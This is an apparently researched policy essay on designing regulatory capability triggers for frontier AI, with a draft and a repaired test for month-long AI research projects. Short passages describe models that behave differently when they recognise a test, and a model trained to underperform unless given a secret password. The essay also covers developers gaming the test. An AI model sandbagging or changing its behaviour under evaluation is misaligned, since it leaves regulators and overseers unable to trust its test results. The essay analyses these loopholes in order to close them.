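A 15% chance would justify the first two responses here but not the pause. Other industries already use several thresholds in this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear plants. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

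The cost rule is hard to apply directly because nobody knows *p* or M for an AI model. Koessler and colleagues agree that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and add that a company whose plans depend on a low estimate has a reason to produce one. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capabilities. It seems right to use the cost rule in the same way, to help the people who write a trigger choose a pass mark. It shouldn't appear in the trigger itself, because every developer would argue about the inputs.

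### Early warnings and the burden of proof

When a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, the cost rule favours setting the alarm early. The alarm also needs to be early because safeguards take time to build. Suppose the length of the longest project AI can complete doubles every four months, and the safeguards needed for AI that can complete month-long projects take eight months to prepare. A developer that starts work when its model completes a month-long project will be eight months late. The alarm has to go off two doublings sooner, when AI can complete projects of about a week. Carnegie's paper calls this margin a "buffer".

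The rule also supports treating a level as crossed unless someone shows otherwise. At a threshold of 10%, a regulator who is only 80% sure that a model is safe should act. Several developers have already been in that position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky proposes a similar default for models that do well on "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. He thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that such a model has the dangerous capability, because no better test remains.

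Both ideas face serious objections. If a regulator's probabilities are accurate, nine out of ten alarms it raises at exactly 10% will be false. Developers will have paid for safeguards they didn't need, and users will have waited for useful products or lost access to them. People will also stop listening to the alarms. More than nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and thinks a company that paused alone during it would mostly seem to be crying wolf.

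The cost rule can account for this objection, because lost credibility is part of the cost of a false alarm. If lost credibility raises F for the security measures in the table from $100 million to $300 million, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. This is a reason to choose cheap first responses and make alarms quick to cancel, but not to wait until everyone is convinced, which could take years for biological risk.

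### One trigger for AGI, or several

Many writers would avoid using AGI as a trigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that AI may show an ability in a test, enter everyday use and transform society at different times, and that each policy should depend on the relevant one. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. There is more reason to tie help for displaced workers to how employers use AI. If both policies depended on a single date for AGI, either the security measures would start too late or the help for workers would start too early.

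A general definition can also miss a system that is dangerous in one area. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that training on certain kinds of data might produce such a system, with poor scores on general benchmarks.

The opposing view has become more prominent since Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki says of the capabilities he expects next that "we may not be testing for them today". A list of specific triggers covers only the dangers someone thought of, whereas a general measure would at least show that something had changed. Rival companies could also compare one number more easily than a dozen separate findings. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) criticizes current company triggers for being divided by type of hazard and purely inward-looking, though it doesn't call for a single measure.

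Pachocki's argument is a good reason to use a general measure to decide when to examine a model more closely. But a regulator can't tell from a general score whether the model needs better protection against theft or a filter for questions about viruses. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute as a first filter and leave the main decisions to capability thresholds. A general score could be used the same way as compute.

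### A first draft

The example here is an AI that can carry out a month-long AI research project unaided. It is an early warning for one of Karnofsky's tripwires. That tripwire is an AI that can do all the work of a leading company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress in some other way. He worries that such a system could create new dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them.

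Anthropic has changed its threshold for this danger. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy's first threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The February 2026 version has a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The new wording is closer to the danger, but it's hard to test before the progress has happened. A threshold based on a month-long project would be less alarming but much easier to test.

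If the trigger fires, the developer must protect the model against theft by criminal groups and let outside inspectors monitor how it uses the model in its own research. It doesn't have to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, because that isn't currently possible, according to a RAND report Anthropic cites. Karnofsky concluded from Anthropic's experience that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that unachievable ones distort a company's judgment of its own models.

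The first draft makes nine choices:

1. **System covered:** any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as in California's law.
2. **Hidden tasks:** twelve AI research projects, drawn by lot from a secret pool. A researcher has already spent a month on each one and kept the results private.
3. **Harness:** the developer's standard software for running AI agents. Nobody may help after the model receives its instructions.
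4. **Pass mark:** in at least six projects, judges who don't know which report is which rate the AI's as good as the researcher's, or better.
5. **Evidence:** the developer's report of all twelve results.
6. **Resolver:** five researchers whom the regulator appoints.
7. **Default:** the model counts as having crossed the level unless the developer shows otherwise.
8. **Review date:** once a year.
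9. **Amendments:** the regulator may change any part after a public consultation.

Karnofsky raises the problem that research tasks can take months to play out before anyone can judge them. Using finished projects helps with this because the judges already know what a competent person found. The test is also fairly cheap. If a month of a researcher's time costs $20,000, twelve projects cost $240,000, plus the computing and the judges' time.

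### How a developer would avoid it

A developer that wanted to escape the safeguards would first try to limit the number of training operations. It could stop at 9 × 10²⁵, or train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It could also call its best model an unfinished experiment, use it internally and submit last year's model for testing.

The developer could avoid the trigger more easily by changing the harness. The draft requires the developer's "standard" software, so the developer could make that version poor at keeping notes and give its own researchers a better one. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that can matter. The developer could also allow the model too little computing power to finish.

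A model might even fail without any such planning. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

The draft also leaves room for luck. A model that can do half of all such projects still has a 39% chance of succeeding on fewer than six out of twelve, and the draft doesn't limit retakes. If the developer submitted three slightly different versions, it would have a 77% chance of getting at least one failing result to show the panel.

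If all this went wrong, the developer could ask the regulator to raise the pass mark, which the draft allows even after the results are known.

### How a critic would set it off early

Someone who wanted the safeguards as soon as possible could manipulate the pool of projects. A project can take a month because it is difficult, or because the researcher spent three weeks waiting for a computer to finish. Someone who helped assemble the pool could fill it with the second kind. Leaking the hidden projects online would also work, because new models would train on them and then pass.

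The default is even easier to exploit. The draft doesn't specify what "shows otherwise" means, so the critic could dismiss every test a model fails by arguing that a better prompt might have succeeded. That doubt would often be reasonable. According to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. Under a strict reading of the default, every new model would therefore permanently count as having crossed the level.

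The critic could also appeal to the spirit of the rule. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that we act on the commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI shows "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The proposal has some merit, because people do get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them. But someone writing a commitment after the fact can choose conditions that AI has already met, and the words "looks like" would cover almost any odd incident. A trigger is more useful if its writers publish it before they know which models will meet it.

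### The repaired version

Lowering the pass mark reduces the effect of luck the most. The table compares two pass marks for a capable model that can do half of such projects and a weak one that can do a tenth.

| Alarm at | Chance of missing the capable model | Chance of a false alarm for the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Six of twelve | 39% | 0.05% |
| Three of twelve | 2% | 11% |

The regulator can use the cost rule to choose between them. Suppose that before the test, it gives a new model a 20% chance of being the capable kind and an 80% chance of being weak. The chance that the model is capable falls to just under 2% if it completes exactly two projects, and to about 14% if it completes exactly three. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act when that chance is above 10%, so it should set the alarm at three projects.

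At that mark, a regulator that tested ten weak models a year would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms that frequent would soon damage the trigger's credibility, so the repaired version lets the developer request a second set of twelve projects, and the alarm ends if the model has completed no more than six of the 24. This would cancel about 94% of false alarms for weak models, while wrongly clearing a capable model only about 1% of the time. These figures assume an honest test with independent projects, and real models won't divide neatly into weak and capable.

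| Part | Repaired wording |
|---|---|
| System covered | Any model above 10²⁶ operations, plus any other system that inspectors choose, including specialised and internal ones |
| Hidden tasks | Twelve unused projects, each of which took a researcher at least 150 hours of active work; no project appears in a second test |
| Harness | The best software that the developer's own researchers use, which outside testers may improve; a computing budget of ten times what the human project cost |
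| Pass mark | Alarm at three of twelve; the developer may request one second set; the alarm ends at six or fewer of 24 |
| Evidence | Every attempt, plus records of how the developer uses the system in its own research; staff may report concealment in confidence |
| Resolver | Five researchers with fixed terms and named substitutes, none with financial ties to a developer or a campaign group; they rule within 14 days |
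| Default | The safeguards apply from the system's first internal use until a test clears it; a clearance lasts six months |
| Review date | Every six months; if the regulator misses a review, the trigger lapses a year later |
| Amendments | The panel may replace projects and testing software at any time; a looser pass mark or weaker safeguard applies only to systems that start testing at least six months after the change |

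Much of the repair takes choices away from the developer. Outside testers can improve the software, and the generous budget accounts for falling prices. Records of ordinary use help when a model behaves differently in tests. If a company's researchers routinely give the model month-long projects, a poor test result isn't very believable. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* makes the related point that a trigger works in practice only if it is clear who has the data needed to detect its conditions.

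The new default is strict but temporary. A developer with a weak model will have to follow the safeguards for a month or two, or less if it submits the model early, and it gains nothing by delaying the test. The critic can't prolong the alarm by continually raising doubts, because the rule now specifies what counts as showing otherwise.

The resolver should be independent because developers have so far mostly judged themselves. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" until suitable outside reviewers exist. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

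The amendment rule is the hardest part to get right. LawAI expects any numerical threshold to become obsolete and wants quick, regular updates to be central to the design. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that policymakers should be able to replace the metric itself, not just the number. But a trigger may not bind people who can rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

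Karnofsky had already answered such critics, arguing that AI changes fast and that a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that no longer help. The old policy also had an escape clause in case rivals pressed ahead without similar safeguards. Both sides are partly right, and they conflict mostly because one company writes, follows and amends the rule. In the repaired version, an outside panel can update the test quickly, but a developer that has just failed can't get the pass mark changed in time to benefit. A law that covers every developer in a market also reduces the need for an escape clause, although developers abroad could still press ahead.

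The repaired trigger still has at least one loophole. A developer could train a model to do poorly at long research projects unless given a secret password, which outside testers might never find. Usage records would be the best defence, but the developer keeps them, so inspectors would need direct access to its computers or an employee willing to talk.
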